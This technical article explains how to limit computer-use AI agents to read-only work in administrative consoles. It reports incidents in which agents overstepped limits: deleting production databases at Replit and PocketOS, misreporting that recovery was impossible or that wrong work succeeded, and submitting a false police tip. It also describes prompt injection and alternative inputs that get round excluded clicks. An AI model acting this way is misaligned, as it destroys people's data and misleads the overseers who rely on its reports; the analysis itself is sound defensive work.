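# Excluding actions from computer-use agents: read-only access to administrative consoles

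## How an agent operates a graphical console

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software by looking at the screen and sending clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. It needs no programming interface, so it can work in old or closed applications that other programs cannot access. Many of these applications are administrative consoles, which are graphical interfaces for managing users, servers, data or settings. Organisations have begun to give console work to agents. In November 2026, OpenAI described how agents from the company Shield navigate legacy portals for IT technicians.

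A console usually shows information and the controls for changing it on the same page. Someone who opens a list of accounts to count them could lock a colleague out with one click. Many tasks, such as an audit or an inventory, only require viewing information. For these, an organisation would like the agent to have read-only access, meaning that it can view information but cannot change anything the managed system stores or does. The organisation can instruct the agent not to change anything. Whether it can also block changes the agent attempts depends on which software a click passes through after the model requests it, and on how much that software can determine about the click.

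### A task that needs only reading

Suppose an agent must list the dormant accounts, those with no sign-in for 90 days, on a company's user-administration page. The page shows a table of 400 accounts, 25 to a screen. Each row gives a name, an email address and a role, followed by three buttons: View, Reset password and Suspend. View opens a details page that includes the date of the last sign-in. Reset password immediately disables the old password and sends the account holder a link for choosing a new one. Suspend opens a confirmation dialog and blocks the account after the user confirms. The agent works in the browser session of an administrator who is allowed to use all three buttons.

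The task requires 400 clicks on View and none on the other two buttons. But those buttons sit beside View in every row, so the agent has to click close to them each time.

### From screenshot to click

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for connecting the company's Claude models to a desktop, gives a current example of the loop that such agents run. A developer writes a program that stands between the model and the computer. The exchange goes like this:

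1. The program sends the model the task and the set of actions the model may request.
2. The model requests a screenshot. The program captures the display and returns the image.
3. The model works out from the image which page is open, what the task still needs and where the next control lies. It then requests an input action, for example a left click 912 pixels from the left edge and 388 from the top.
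4. The program performs the click and returns a short acknowledgement. The text "OK" is enough.
5. The model requests a new screenshot, infers from it what the click did, and requests the next action. The loop ends when the model replies in ordinary text without requesting anything, or when the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

In the third step, the model only produces a request, which the developer's program carries out, typically inside a virtual machine or container. That program is therefore an enforcement point, a place where something can check an attempted action and stop it. The browser and the console's server are also enforcement points.

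Anthropic's current toolset, dated August 2026, has 17 actions, each of which a developer can switch off.

| Purpose | Actions |
|---|---|
| Observe the screen | `screenshot`, `zoom`, `cursor_position` |
| Move the pointer or the page | `mouse_move`, `scroll` |
| Press mouse buttons | `left_click`, `right_click`, `middle_click`, `double_click`, `triple_click`, `left_click_drag`, `left_mouse_down`, `left_mouse_up` |
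| Use the keyboard | `type`, `key`, `hold_key` |
| Pause | `wait` |

None of the 17 actions is specific to accounts or passwords. The same `left_click` can open a page of details or reset a password, depending on what is under the pointer. The coordinates are optional, and without them the click lands wherever the pointer already is. On most web pages, an agent can also press a button without the mouse by pressing Tab a few times and then Return.

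A separate round trip for every click is slow, so the model can also request several actions in one reply, which Anthropic calls a batch action. To look up one account, a batch might click the search box, type a name and take a screenshot. The program runs the actions in order. If one fails, the program skips the rest and returns a fixed error message for each skipped action. The model then plans again.

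An action counts as failed only when the program could not perform it, for example because the coordinates lay outside the display. A click that lands on Reset password instead of View counts as a success, and the rest of the batch runs. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) warns that when an early action misses, the later ones proceed on stale assumptions. The guide recommends batches for self-contained steps, such as filling in several fields of a form, and advises against them when the agent is exploring an interface or recovering from an error.

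Batches also weaken confirmation dialogs. If the model clicks Suspend and presses Return in one batch, and Return activates the dialog's confirm button, the dialog opens and closes before the model receives a screenshot of it. Because one reply can complete the whole sequence, Anthropic tells developers who want a human to approve consequential actions to put the check before each action.

### Coordinates and element trees

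The browser also represents a web page without pixels, as a document object model (DOM), a tree of elements such as tables, rows and buttons. From the DOM it derives the accessibility tree, a simpler version for screen readers that gives each element's role and name. The toolset in Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a companion to the desktop one, lets the model read the accessibility tree as text, with a reference for each element. One row of the user table would appear roughly as button "View" [ref_31], button "Reset password" [ref_32], button "Suspend" [ref_33].

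To open the account, the model outputs a click action on ref_31, and the developer's program looks up the element it refers to. The model doesn't have to estimate the button's position, and the reference still works if the layout shifts. The reference expires when the tab loads another page or the content changes substantially. The program should then return an error so that the model reads the page again.

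The tree helps with excluding actions as well as with accuracy. A program that receives a request to click ref_33 can look up the element and find a button named Suspend, but if the request gives only coordinates, the program must do extra work to find out what is at that position.

There is some evidence that agents also perform better this way. In *HealthAdminBench*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) gave agents 135 administrative tasks in a simulated hospital record system, two insurers' portals and a fax system. Agents generally completed more tasks with the accessibility tree than with screenshots alone. However, every element on the simulated pages had a clean, stable identifier, which is rare in real portals.

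The tree is often missing where an administrator would most want it. Anthropic's examples are interfaces that a page draws as a single image, remote-desktop windows, long lists that keep only a few rows loaded, and frames embedded from other sites. There, the model has to fall back on screenshots and coordinates. Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026) point out in *LegacyWorld* that staff in healthcare and public administration often reach their older systems only through a remote desktop or a graphical interface.

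### Why consoles are hard

The user table shows 75 buttons at a time, with only three different labels. A model working from a screenshot has to find a name at the left of the table and follow the row across to the correct button. The accessibility tree does not remove the difficulty, because it contains 25 buttons named Suspend, and a model that reads every label correctly can still act on the wrong person.

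Much of what the agent needs is also off screen, on later pages of the table, in collapsed menus, or on pages that open only when it clicks View. Anthropic describes dropdown menus that open as part of the operating system rather than the web page, so a capture of the page omits them and the agent appears to fail for no reason. Finding the right page also takes skill. *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark of 300 tasks in the business software Salesforce, includes the work of a platform administrator and notes that people usually need formal training before they can find their way around the platform.

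Confirmation dialogs offer limited protection against mistakes. Many ask only "Are you sure?" without naming the account, so an agent that opened the dialog from the wrong row can't detect the error from the screenshot. Pages that load in parts can also cause errors. After a table's rows appear, a notice may load above them and push them down, so a click based on an earlier screenshot can land on a different row.

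*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software environments as semantically dense, meaning that a small icon or checkbox can have large consequences. A misreading that would have no further effect in a chat can delete a file or cause a lasting misconfiguration in a console.

Agents now rarely fail at short desktop tasks. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (openJiuwen Team, 2026) reports a score of 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a standard benchmark whose tasks take a person a couple of minutes. Agents are much less reliable on longer work. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests them on 108 workflows across email, banking, business portals and desktop applications, with a median length of about 1.6 hours for a human. The best model at publication, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the workflows. Steel.dev's leaderboard now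 lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7%, but Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading for that run, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The same run scored 77.9% with partial credit, so agents get most of the steps right but still leave something wrong or missing in more than half of the workflows.

For read-only access, the state in which the agent leaves the system matters more than its completion rate, but few benchmarks measure it. Reintjes and colleagues measured it by running six models through 28 Windows workflows, many of them in business administration and medical practice, and then comparing files and database records with what each workflow permitted. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 78.6% of the workflows correctly. In another three workflows (10.7%), it reported success although the result was wrong. Kimi K2.5 ended with an invalid outcome in 35.7% of the workflows. GPT-5.4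 had no invalid outcomes, but it completed only one workflow.

In one of these runs, an agent created a new patient, returned a plausible record and reported success, but the insurance number in the database was 4212505 instead of 1234567890.

The rates are a rough guide to today's agents. Each model attempted each workflow once, newer models have replaced all six, and the invalid outcomes include wrong answers as well as unwanted changes. Still, every model that completed most of the workflows also had some invalid outcomes.

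### Instructions, filters and structural exclusion

An exclusion rule defines what the agent must not do, whatever the method of enforcement. In the dormant-accounts task, the agent must not change any account. There are broadly three ways to enforce this rule.

The first way to exclude an action is to forbid it in the instructions. Chen and colleagues model a computer-use agent as a policy π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At step t, the probability of each action a depends on the agent's internal state h, its partial observation of the screen o, the user's goal g and the constraints c. An instruction is part of c, so it can make a click on Suspend very improbable, but the model can still choose that click.

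As a second, external safeguard, Anthropic runs classifiers over the screenshots and other results that go back to the model. When a classifier flags a likely attempt to plant instructions, it steers the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. The classifiers are probabilistic and miss some attempts, and Anthropic describes them as one layer of defence rather than a complete solution.

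Structural exclusion means enforcing the rule outside the model, so that the action fails even if the model attempts it. In the openJiuwen Team's formal description of their agent, such a rule sits in an admission function χ between the model and the machine. If χ allows an action, the machine moves to the state that the action produces. If χ refuses, the machine's state does not change and the model receives a refusal. An action that χ always refuses therefore has no effect on the machine, however likely the model is to request it. The team's agent uses χ mainly to block calls that keep failing in the same way, not as a security measure.

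The difference grows with the length of the task, because an error rate that seems negligible for one account can be unacceptable for a routine job covering hundreds. Suppose, for illustration, that instructions and filters together reduced the chance of an accidental password reset to one in a thousand for each account the agent opens, and that the errors were independent. Over 400 accounts, the chance of at least one reset would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%.

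Real systems mix these methods, sometimes within a single component. Before the openJiuwen agent starts work, a preliminary pass inspects the machine to see whether the task is feasible. The designers impose a structural restriction by giving this pass only read-only tools. However, one of those tools is a command shell, for which they rely on an instruction not to change anything. Describing the tools as "read-only" therefore overstates the protection. When assessing any such arrangement, it is useful to check which actions the machine would block.

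### Least privilege and complete mediation

The ideas behind structural exclusion are much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out design principles for secure systems, two of which apply directly to consoles.

Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. The dormant-accounts task requires permission to view accounts, so an agent that can also suspend them has more permission than it needs, even if it never uses it. Anthropic similarly advises developers whose agents must work in a logged-in session to use a dedicated account with low privileges and to keep human confirmation for actions that change accounts.

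Complete mediation is the principle that a system must check every access to every object. A rule that prevents an agent from suspending accounts must therefore cover more than the Suspend button, because a keyboard shortcut, a bulk-edit page, a script or a direct call to the console's programming interface (API) may also suspend an account.

Agents in consoles tend to violate least privilege by default because they act through an administrator's session. When an administrator signs in, the browser attaches proof of that sign-in to every request it sends, and the server accepts any request the administrator is allowed to make. The agent therefore holds all of the session's permissions, whether or not its task needs them, which security researchers call ambient authority. If the agent's task is only to make a list but it sends a request to suspend an account, the server can't detect the mismatch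 from the request. Chen and colleagues draw a related distinction between the action a model selects and the permission the system exercises.

Complete mediation faces a different obstacle, the semantic gap. The rule is about suspending a user, but the program that performs the agent's input actions receives a click at (1004, 388). Anthropic's documentation includes a sample function for checking that requested actions are "safe and valid". For a left click, it tests whether the coordinates fall within a display of 1024 by 768 pixels. This is a sensible guard against malformed requests, but it would approve a click on any Suspend button on the screen.

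More information about what a click will do becomes available at each stage after the model issues it. The browser matches the click to a button named Suspend. If the console works in the usual way, the browser then sends a web request that identifies the account and the operation. The console's server must resolve that request to a specific action, such as suspending account 417, before carrying it out. The agent's developer can easily add a check close to the model, but little of this information is available there. The server has the most information, but the developer may not control it.

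### Where unwanted actions come from

An agent can end up pressing Suspend for three quite different reasons.

The agent may misjudge a position, follow the wrong row, or act on a screen that has since changed. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which scores agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals instead of final results alone, lists click errors and actions unrelated to the goal among the characteristic failures of current models.

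An agent may fall for prompt injection, which is text or images it reads and wrongly takes as instructions. Consoles contain a lot of text that outsiders wrote. For example, an account holder could change their display name in the user table to an instruction to suspend the account below. Anthropic trains its models to resist such attacks, but warns that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

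The model may also take actions beyond its task without a slip or an attacker causing them. After finding 60 dormant accounts, it might suspend them as the apparent next step. If a details page will not open, it might reset a password to get in. Anthropic lists among the tool's limitations that Claude may "take unexpected actions to solve problems".

Different remedies address different causes. A better view of the screen reduces mistakes but does not stop an agent that intends to press the button. Injection classifiers look for planted instructions, so they do not catch a bad idea that comes from the model itself. A dialog that names the account may catch a misclick, but an agent that has decided to suspend that account will confirm. A server that refuses the suspension blocks it whether the cause is a mistake, a planted instruction or the model's own decision.

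## Restrictions given as instructions: incidents and tests

The simplest exclusion rule for the dormant-accounts task is a sentence in the prompt telling the agent to read the accounts and not change them. A developer can put it in the system prompt, which the model receives at the start of every session, or in a file of project rules. A user can type it into the chat. In each case, the model receives the rule as text, along with the task and everything it reads while working, and nothing outside the model checks its next action against the rule.

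Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 involved agents under written rules of this kind. In two, at Replit and PocketOS, the agent wrote code and sent commands without using a graphical interface. In the third, an Anthropic model filled in a web form meant for people. None took place in an administrative console, so the incidents are evidence of how models treat instructions but not of how well they use a console's controls.

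### The Replit database, July 2025

Replit is an online platform where customers build applications by describing them to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, had spent nine days building an app there when the agent deleted the live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared what Fortune (2025) describes as a "code and action freeze", intended to prevent any change to production systems, the ones that serve real users. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. The agent kept changing code, and it ran destructive commands after some database queries returned no results.

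The freeze existed only as a written instruction, and SaaStr reports that Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce one. The agent also had far more authority than it needed. The app's development and live versions shared a database, which Lemkin had not realised, so commands that would have been harmless on test data reached the real records.

Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. This was false, and SaaStr later recovered the data. Because an agent's report may be wrong, an organisation that checks whether an agent kept to its rules has to look at the system's records.

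Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes within 72 hours. Replit would separate development databases from production databases and confine the agent to development by default. It would also add a one-click restore, give the agent access to documentation on backups, and introduce a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking changes to code or data. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

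Replit has since built a read-only arrangement much like the one a console audit needs. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can query production data through a read replica, a regularly updated copy that accepts no changes, but cannot modify the production database. The agent can still change production indirectly, because it can add or delete tables and columns in the development database, and publishing the app applies those structural changes to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the protection then depends on the user reviewing those changes carefully.

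### The PocketOS volume, April 2026

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database. It used a single request to the API of Railway, the company's hosting provider, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two first-hand accounts agree on the main events. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Without asking, it deleted a storage volume to fix the problem, using an API token it had found on the machine in a file unrelated to its task. The volume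 turned out to hold production data.

Some later retellings get the credential wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and then tracked down the backups. Crane and Abdelwahab both describe a Railway token and a single request that deleted the volume and its backups.

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains and did not know that it could delete anything else. It was an account-scoped token, the broadest type Railway issues. Crane argues that every Railway token is "effectively root", with unlimited permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, for a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. The two are partly talking about different limits. Railway's narrower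 tokens restrict which part of an account a script can reach, while Crane also wanted to restrict operations, so that a token for managing domains could not delete storage anywhere.

The agent had been given written rules in Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's project rules. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them, and another against guessing. Crane presents this reply as a confession.

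The evidence that the agent disobeyed its instructions is mixed. The first rule did not literally cover deleting a storage volume, which is not a command in git, a tool for tracking versions of code. But the deletion was plainly the kind of action the rule was meant to prevent, and the agent's reply described it as far worse than the git commands the rule mentions. The rule against guessing applied more directly, since the agent said it had assumed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. However, the model wrote this explanation afterwards, in answer to a question, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

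When Crane wrote, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and the newer data still seemed lost. Railway has since recovered that data and changed its API. Deletions through the API used to take effect immediately, while customers had 48 hours to undo deletions made in the graphical dashboard. The 48-hour window now applies to both, and Railway also delays the deletion of backups. This is not a structural exclusion, because an agent can still request a deletion, but someone now has two days to notice and undo it.

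### Anthropic's evaluations, October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases from the company's own testing and everyday work. It groups them into four categories. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In the other three, it exploited a software flaw or worked around an access restriction.

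According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. In July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene. The site contained no description of a perpetrator. The tip ended up as spam and never reached investigators, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

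Anthropic had given the model a fairly specific list of prohibitions. Bot Mutiny reports that the list barred it from signing in anywhere, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. The list does not clearly cover a false witness statement, although most people would know without a written rule that they should not send one to the police.

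A list of forbidden actions allows everything not on it. Because this model had live internet access, that included using any public form it came across. Default deny, under which a system refuses whatever its owner has not expressly allowed, would have suited a test on random pages better, because nobody could have listed in advance all the forms the model might find.

A sixth prohibition could have covered this particular form. Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Some cases involved the websites of federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency.

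### How often agents keep to a written rule

The incidents show that agents can break written rules, but not how often, because nobody counts the sessions in which agents followed the rules. A controlled test that runs the same tasks with and without the rule can give a better estimate.

Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, ran such a test on the code of a real business system with more than 2,900 Java and XML files. They gave two versions of each of 40 maintenance tasks to a coding agent based on OpenAI's Codex. One version contained only the request. The other added a "boundary contract", which marked files as editable, inspect-only, required or protected. The agent may read an inspect-only file but should leave it unchanged, much like a console page in the dormant-accounts task.

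The contract was only advisory. The agent had the same tools and permissions in both versions, so it could still edit a protected file. The researchers then compared its edits with an answer key it had not seen.

| Total over 40 tasks | Request only | Request and contract |
|---|---|---|
| Expected edits made | 46 | 74 |
| Expected edits missed | 62 | 34 |
| Extra edits | 56 | 22 |
| Tasks with a fully acceptable result | 9 | 18 |

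The first row is calculated from the published F1 scores of 0.438 without the contract and 0.726 with it, which combine the three kinds of edit into one number. If h is the number of expected edits made, m the number missed and e the number of extra edits, then F1 = 2h / (2h + m + e). Solving for h gives 46 and 74, respectively. Without the contract, 56 of the agent's 102 edits (55%) were ones it should not have made, compared with 22 of 96 (23%) with the contract.

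The improvement is large, but the contracts may have permitted some of the 22 extra edits, because a separate agent had drafted them from general knowledge about the code and some were too narrow or incomplete. The contracts also helped the agent find the right files, which would reduce stray edits even if it ignored the prohibitions. To partly address this, Eun and colleagues looked only at the 21 tasks in which both versions of the agent had edited at least one of the same files, and extra edits still fell from 29 to 9. They ran each task only once per version, so it is unclear how much the numbers would vary between runs.

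The agent in this study edited files and never had to find a button. In a console, an agent can also break a rule by misclicking, even when it is trying to follow that rule. Reintjes and colleagues' Windows tests are closer to console work, but they don't give a compliance rate either.

Developers' own tests suggest that newer models are more careful. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, covers tests in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6, the model involved at PocketOS. These tests used prefills, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's output and the model continues it. When Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview's outputs more broadly, it found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of them.

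These percentages describe the same model but differ by a factor of more than a thousand. They measure different behaviour in very different situations. The prefill tests deliberately put the model in a position where destructive behaviour is likely. Monitoring covers many completions in which there is no restriction to circumvent, and it counts only the attempts it detects. Neither percentage can be used to predict how often an agent would suspend an account while auditing a particular console.

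### The case for instructions

Instructions can express rules that no enforcement point can apply. A browser filter can block every form on a police website, but it can't distinguish an honest tip from an invented one. An administrator might want the agent to stop if a page looks different from usual, or to avoid opening records that seem to involve a complaint against a colleague. These rules depend on what a page means, and in most setups only the model can judge that.

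Anyone can also add an instruction in a minute and change it the next day, without access to the console's server or a new feature from the vendor. This is especially useful with old applications, which may have no suitable permission for an administrator to assign.

Such instructions can also improve the work. In the boundary-contract study, the number of fully acceptable results doubled. Eun and colleagues also cite an evaluation by Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), which found that coding agents tend to follow the instructions in a project's guidance files, but that the files did not generally help them complete more tasks.

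Even when the server blocks an action, it helps to tell the agent in advance that the action is forbidden. An agent that knows it is not allowed to reset passwords can report an inaccessible page and move on. Otherwise it may treat the refusal as a technical problem to solve, as the Cursor agent did with the credential mismatch.

Advisory rules are also more flexible. Some agents in the study failed because the contract was too narrow, and strict enforcement could have made this worse by blocking edits that the task required. An agent under an advisory rule can notice that the rule is mistaken and either ask or go ahead. This is a serious argument against rigid limits for ordinary maintenance work, but a much weaker one for an audit, where changing an account is never part of doing the task correctly.

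### Why a low violation rate is not an exclusion

Crane concludes from the PocketOS deletion that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that limits should be enforced through APIs and tokens. One objection is that agents keep getting better at following instructions. Companies already trust human administrators who could delete everything. If an agent broke its instructions only once in a million tasks, many companies would reasonably accept the risk.

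It is difficult to confirm that the rate is so low. Suppose a company runs 300 test tasks and sees no violations. If the true violation rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That is about 5% when p is 1%, so at the 95% confidence level the test rules out only rates above roughly 1%. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 runs without a violation. It would have to repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changed significantly. A test with no violations in 40 tasks, the size of the boundary-contract study, would rule out only rates above about 7%.

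A permission set on the server is much easier to test than an instruction. An administrator can sign in with the agent's account, try to suspend a test user and see whether the server refuses. If it does, it will refuse the same request from any model using that account, whatever the prompt contains, as long as the account's permissions don't change.

Test results are also averages over the test tasks, and an agent may do much worse on a company's own console. If a confusing error message leads a model to try a password reset, fifty copies of the agent that encounter the message overnight may all try it. Their failures are then not independent, and a failure rate that looked tolerable in testing can lead to fifty resets. An attacker can also try different wordings of a planted instruction until one works, and a low failure rate on ordinary tasks doesn't show how often that attack will succeed.

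The damage an agent can do by violating an instruction depends on its authority. At Replit, the agent could write to live customer data while working on an unfinished app, and at PocketOS, a token meant for domain names could delete a database. Better instructions might have made either deletion less likely, but they would not have reduced what the agent was able to destroy.

Enforced limits can also fail. Cursor markets its Plan Mode as restricting the agent to read-only operations until the user approves a plan. In December 2025, according to Crane, a member of the Cursor team acknowledged a "critical bug" in how the mode enforced its limits, after an agent had deleted files and stopped programs that were running. The user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. A bug like this can make an enforced restriction as unreliable as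 a prompt, but engineers can trace the bug to specific code, fix it and test the fix. That is rarely possible when a model disregards an instruction.

For the dormant-accounts task, the administrator should keep the prompt's instruction not to change anything, because it helps the agent plan and covers cases nobody foresaw. The agent should also work from an account that cannot suspend users or reset passwords, if the console offers one.

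## Removing clicks and keystrokes by tool, application or website

Some consoles do not offer an account that can view users but not change them. The agent's developer can instead remove input actions, so that the agent cannot press buttons. Current products set such limits for single actions, whole applications or websites. Reading a console usually requires clicking, which is a problem at every level.

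### Switching off single actions

Each of the 17 actions in Anthropic's toolset has an `enabled` setting, which is on by default. If a developer turns it off for `left_click`, Anthropic leaves that action out of the definitions the model receives. The full toolset adds about 4,500 tokens to a request, and turning off `zoom` removes about 410 of them.

A model can still request an action that is not on its list, and Anthropic tells developers to answer such a request with an error. Anthropic can only make a click unlikely, so blocking it is up to the developer's program.

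Anthropic's sample program doesn't check the `enabled` settings before running an action. It looks up the requested action by name, runs the matching code, and reports an error if there is none. If a developer switches off `left_click` in the request but leaves the clicking code in place, the program would still carry out any click request it received. Deleting that code prevents this. The developer can test the change without a model by sending the program a made-up click request and confirming that it returns an error.

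Google's *Computer Use*, the guide to the same capability in its Gemini models, describes a similar arrangement. The developer lists unwanted actions under `excluded_predefined_functions`, and the developer's own code carries out whatever the model requests. Google's sample code doesn't check requests against that list either. When it receives an action it doesn't implement, it does nothing and sends the model a new screenshot without an error. Since the page looks unchanged, the model may respond as if its click had missed. Under Anthropic's scheme, the refusal counts as a failed action and stops the batch.

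### Reading the user table without clicking

To stop the dormant-accounts agent from clicking or typing, a developer would withhold the eight mouse-button actions and the three keyboard actions. That would leave `screenshot`, `zoom`, `cursor_position`, `mouse_move`, `scroll` and `wait`.

With these, the agent can scroll through the first 25 accounts, enlarge the small print, and read each person's name, email address and role. It cannot turn to the second page of the table or press View to find the date of the last sign-in. So it sees only 25 of the 400 accounts and cannot tell whether any of them is dormant.

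Even these six actions can occasionally change something. In some desktop programs, scrolling with the pointer over a number field or drop-down list changes its value. This matters only if the console saves changes without a further click, but a developer should check for it before describing the agent as read-only.

If the developer restores `left_click`, the agent can finish the job, but it can also reset a password with one click, or suspend an account with two, one on the button and one on the confirmation dialog. The setting controls an action regardless of its target. Opening an account and suspending it use the same input action, so no selection from the 17 actions lets the agent do the first without also letting it do the second.

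One way around this is to prepare the console before the agent starts. If the console lets users choose the table's columns and length, an administrator could add the date of the last sign-in and display all 400 rows on one page. The agent would then only need to scroll.

Alternatively, the developer can replace clicks with a narrower custom tool, which both companies allow alongside the standard actions. Google's example for Android phones excludes eight browser actions and adds three custom ones, including `open_app`. For the console, a developer could withhold every click and keystroke and add an `open_account` tool, which takes an account number and makes the program load that account's details page. The agent's worst mistake with this tool would be to open the wrong record. The tool should accept only a number, because one that accepted any web address might load a page that makes a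 change as soon as it opens.

Someone has to write such a tool for each console and each kind of page. That removes much of the appeal of a computer-use agent, which is supposed to work with software that nobody has adapted for it. The effort may be worthwhile for a monthly audit of one console, but probably not for an agent that has to navigate dozens of unfamiliar portals.

A compromise that takes less work is to allow clicks only in one part of the screen, such as the column of View buttons. This is fragile because the same part of the screen may contain a different button once a details page or a dialog opens. Anthropic's sample function for validating actions would be a poor template for such a rule. It checks only left clicks that come with coordinates, so it approves every double click and any left click without coordinates.

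### Other ways to press the same button

A developer who withholds only `left_click` has not removed clicking. Several of the remaining actions can press Suspend on an ordinary web page.

| Action still enabled | How the agent could press Suspend |
|---|---|
| `left_mouse_down` and `left_mouse_up` | Move the pointer over the button, press and release |
| `double_click` or `triple_click` | Use either one, since each includes an ordinary click |
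| `left_click_drag` | Start and end the drag on the button |
| `key` | Press Tab until the button has the keyboard focus, then Return |
| `hold_key` | Hold Return briefly while the button has the focus |
| `type` | Type a space while the button has the focus |

Anthropic includes `left_mouse_down` and `left_mouse_up` for drags that the ordinary drag action cannot express, such as selecting cells in a spreadsheet. A developer who thinks of them as drawing tools could easily leave them on. The keyboard is just as effective, because one `key` request can repeat a key up to 100 times, enough to reach any of the 75 buttons on the screen if few other controls come before them.

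Whether `type` alone can press a button depends on the developer's program. If the program turns a tab character in the text into a press of the Tab key, the agent can move the focus to a button and activate it by typing.

Gemini's `type_text_at` action, which fills in a text field at given coordinates, can also act as a click. Google's sample code carries it out by clicking at the coordinates, clearing the field, typing the text and, if the request specifies it, pressing Enter. An agent could therefore suspend an account with a single typing request, even if the developer excluded `click_at` and kept `type_text_at` only for filling in search boxes. If the model gives the coordinates of Suspend, the click opens the confirmation dialog, and pressing Enter may confirm it.

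The developer therefore has to remove all the equivalent actions together, and a list of exclusions is a risky way to do this. Anything the developer overlooks stays available, as web forms did when the prohibitions given to Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't mention them. The list can also become outdated, because Anthropic enables every action by default and notes that later versions of the toolset can add new ones. Default deny is safer here because a program that contains code for only the six permitted actions will refuse a new kind of click along with the old ones.

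An agent without a mouse may still be able to change accounts through other tools in the request, such as a command shell. Anthropic's introductory example gives the model a shell alongside the computer toolset.

### Limits by application

Anthropic's desktop products apply the same idea to whole programs. According to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, the user must approve each app the first time Claude needs it in a session. The type of app then determines how much control Claude gets, and the user cannot change that level of control.

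| Level | What Claude can do | Apps |
|---|---|---|
| View only | Look at the app's window but not act in it | Web browsers and trading platforms |
| Click only | Use the mouse for clicking and scrolling, without any keyboard input | Terminals and code editors |
| Full control | Use both mouse and keyboard freely, including for dragging | Everything else |

Anthropic's current documents differ on trading platforms. *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, which covers the command-line version, also lists them as view-only. *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a more recent help article for the desktop app, describes investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps as "blocked by default". Both could be true if a user can lift the block and Claude then gets view-only access, but none of the three documents confirms this.

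Click-only access makes sense for a terminal, where people do nearly everything by typing commands. It gives less protection in a code editor, which usually has a button for running the open program. It would protect almost nothing on the user-administration page, because the agent could still lock people out by clicking. It would also stop the agent from typing in the search box, which is harmless and useful.

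Click-only access stops changes that require text, such as editing an email address. Some consoles make an administrator type a server's name before deleting it, and an agent without a keyboard could not get past that dialog unless the screen offered another way to enter text. This protection depends on how the vendor designed each dialog, so an administrator would have to check them.

Claude may still be able to change things in an administrative console when the browser is marked "view only". Most modern consoles run in a browser, so this restriction looks closer to what an audit needs, but Anthropic imposes it partly to steer Claude towards a better tool. For work on websites, that tool is a Chrome extension, which Claude uses if the user has installed it and which can click and type in the user's logged-in sessions.

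An agent gets full control of a console that runs as an ordinary desktop program, because the console falls under "everything else". The same presumably applies to a remote-desktop program, in which case one approval would cover every application on the remote machine, because the category applies to the program on the user's own computer.

Users can put apps on a denied list, but Anthropic warns that Claude may still affect a denied app through one it is allowed to use. In the example from Anthropic's help article, clicking a link in an email program can open Chrome, even if the user never granted access to Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening. If the link approves a request as soon as the page loads, and the administrator is signed in, the click changes the console even though Claude can neither see nor control the browser.

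For now, few organisations could use these levels for console work. Anthropic offers the feature only on its plans for individuals, not on its Team and Enterprise plans. It also advises against using the feature for sensitive information, including apps that contain other people's personal data, which covers a table of 400 employees.

### Limits by website

A browser can set limits by website because it always has the address of the page the agent is acting on. It usually applies these limits by origin, which is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. For example, all pages under https://admin.example.com belong to one origin.

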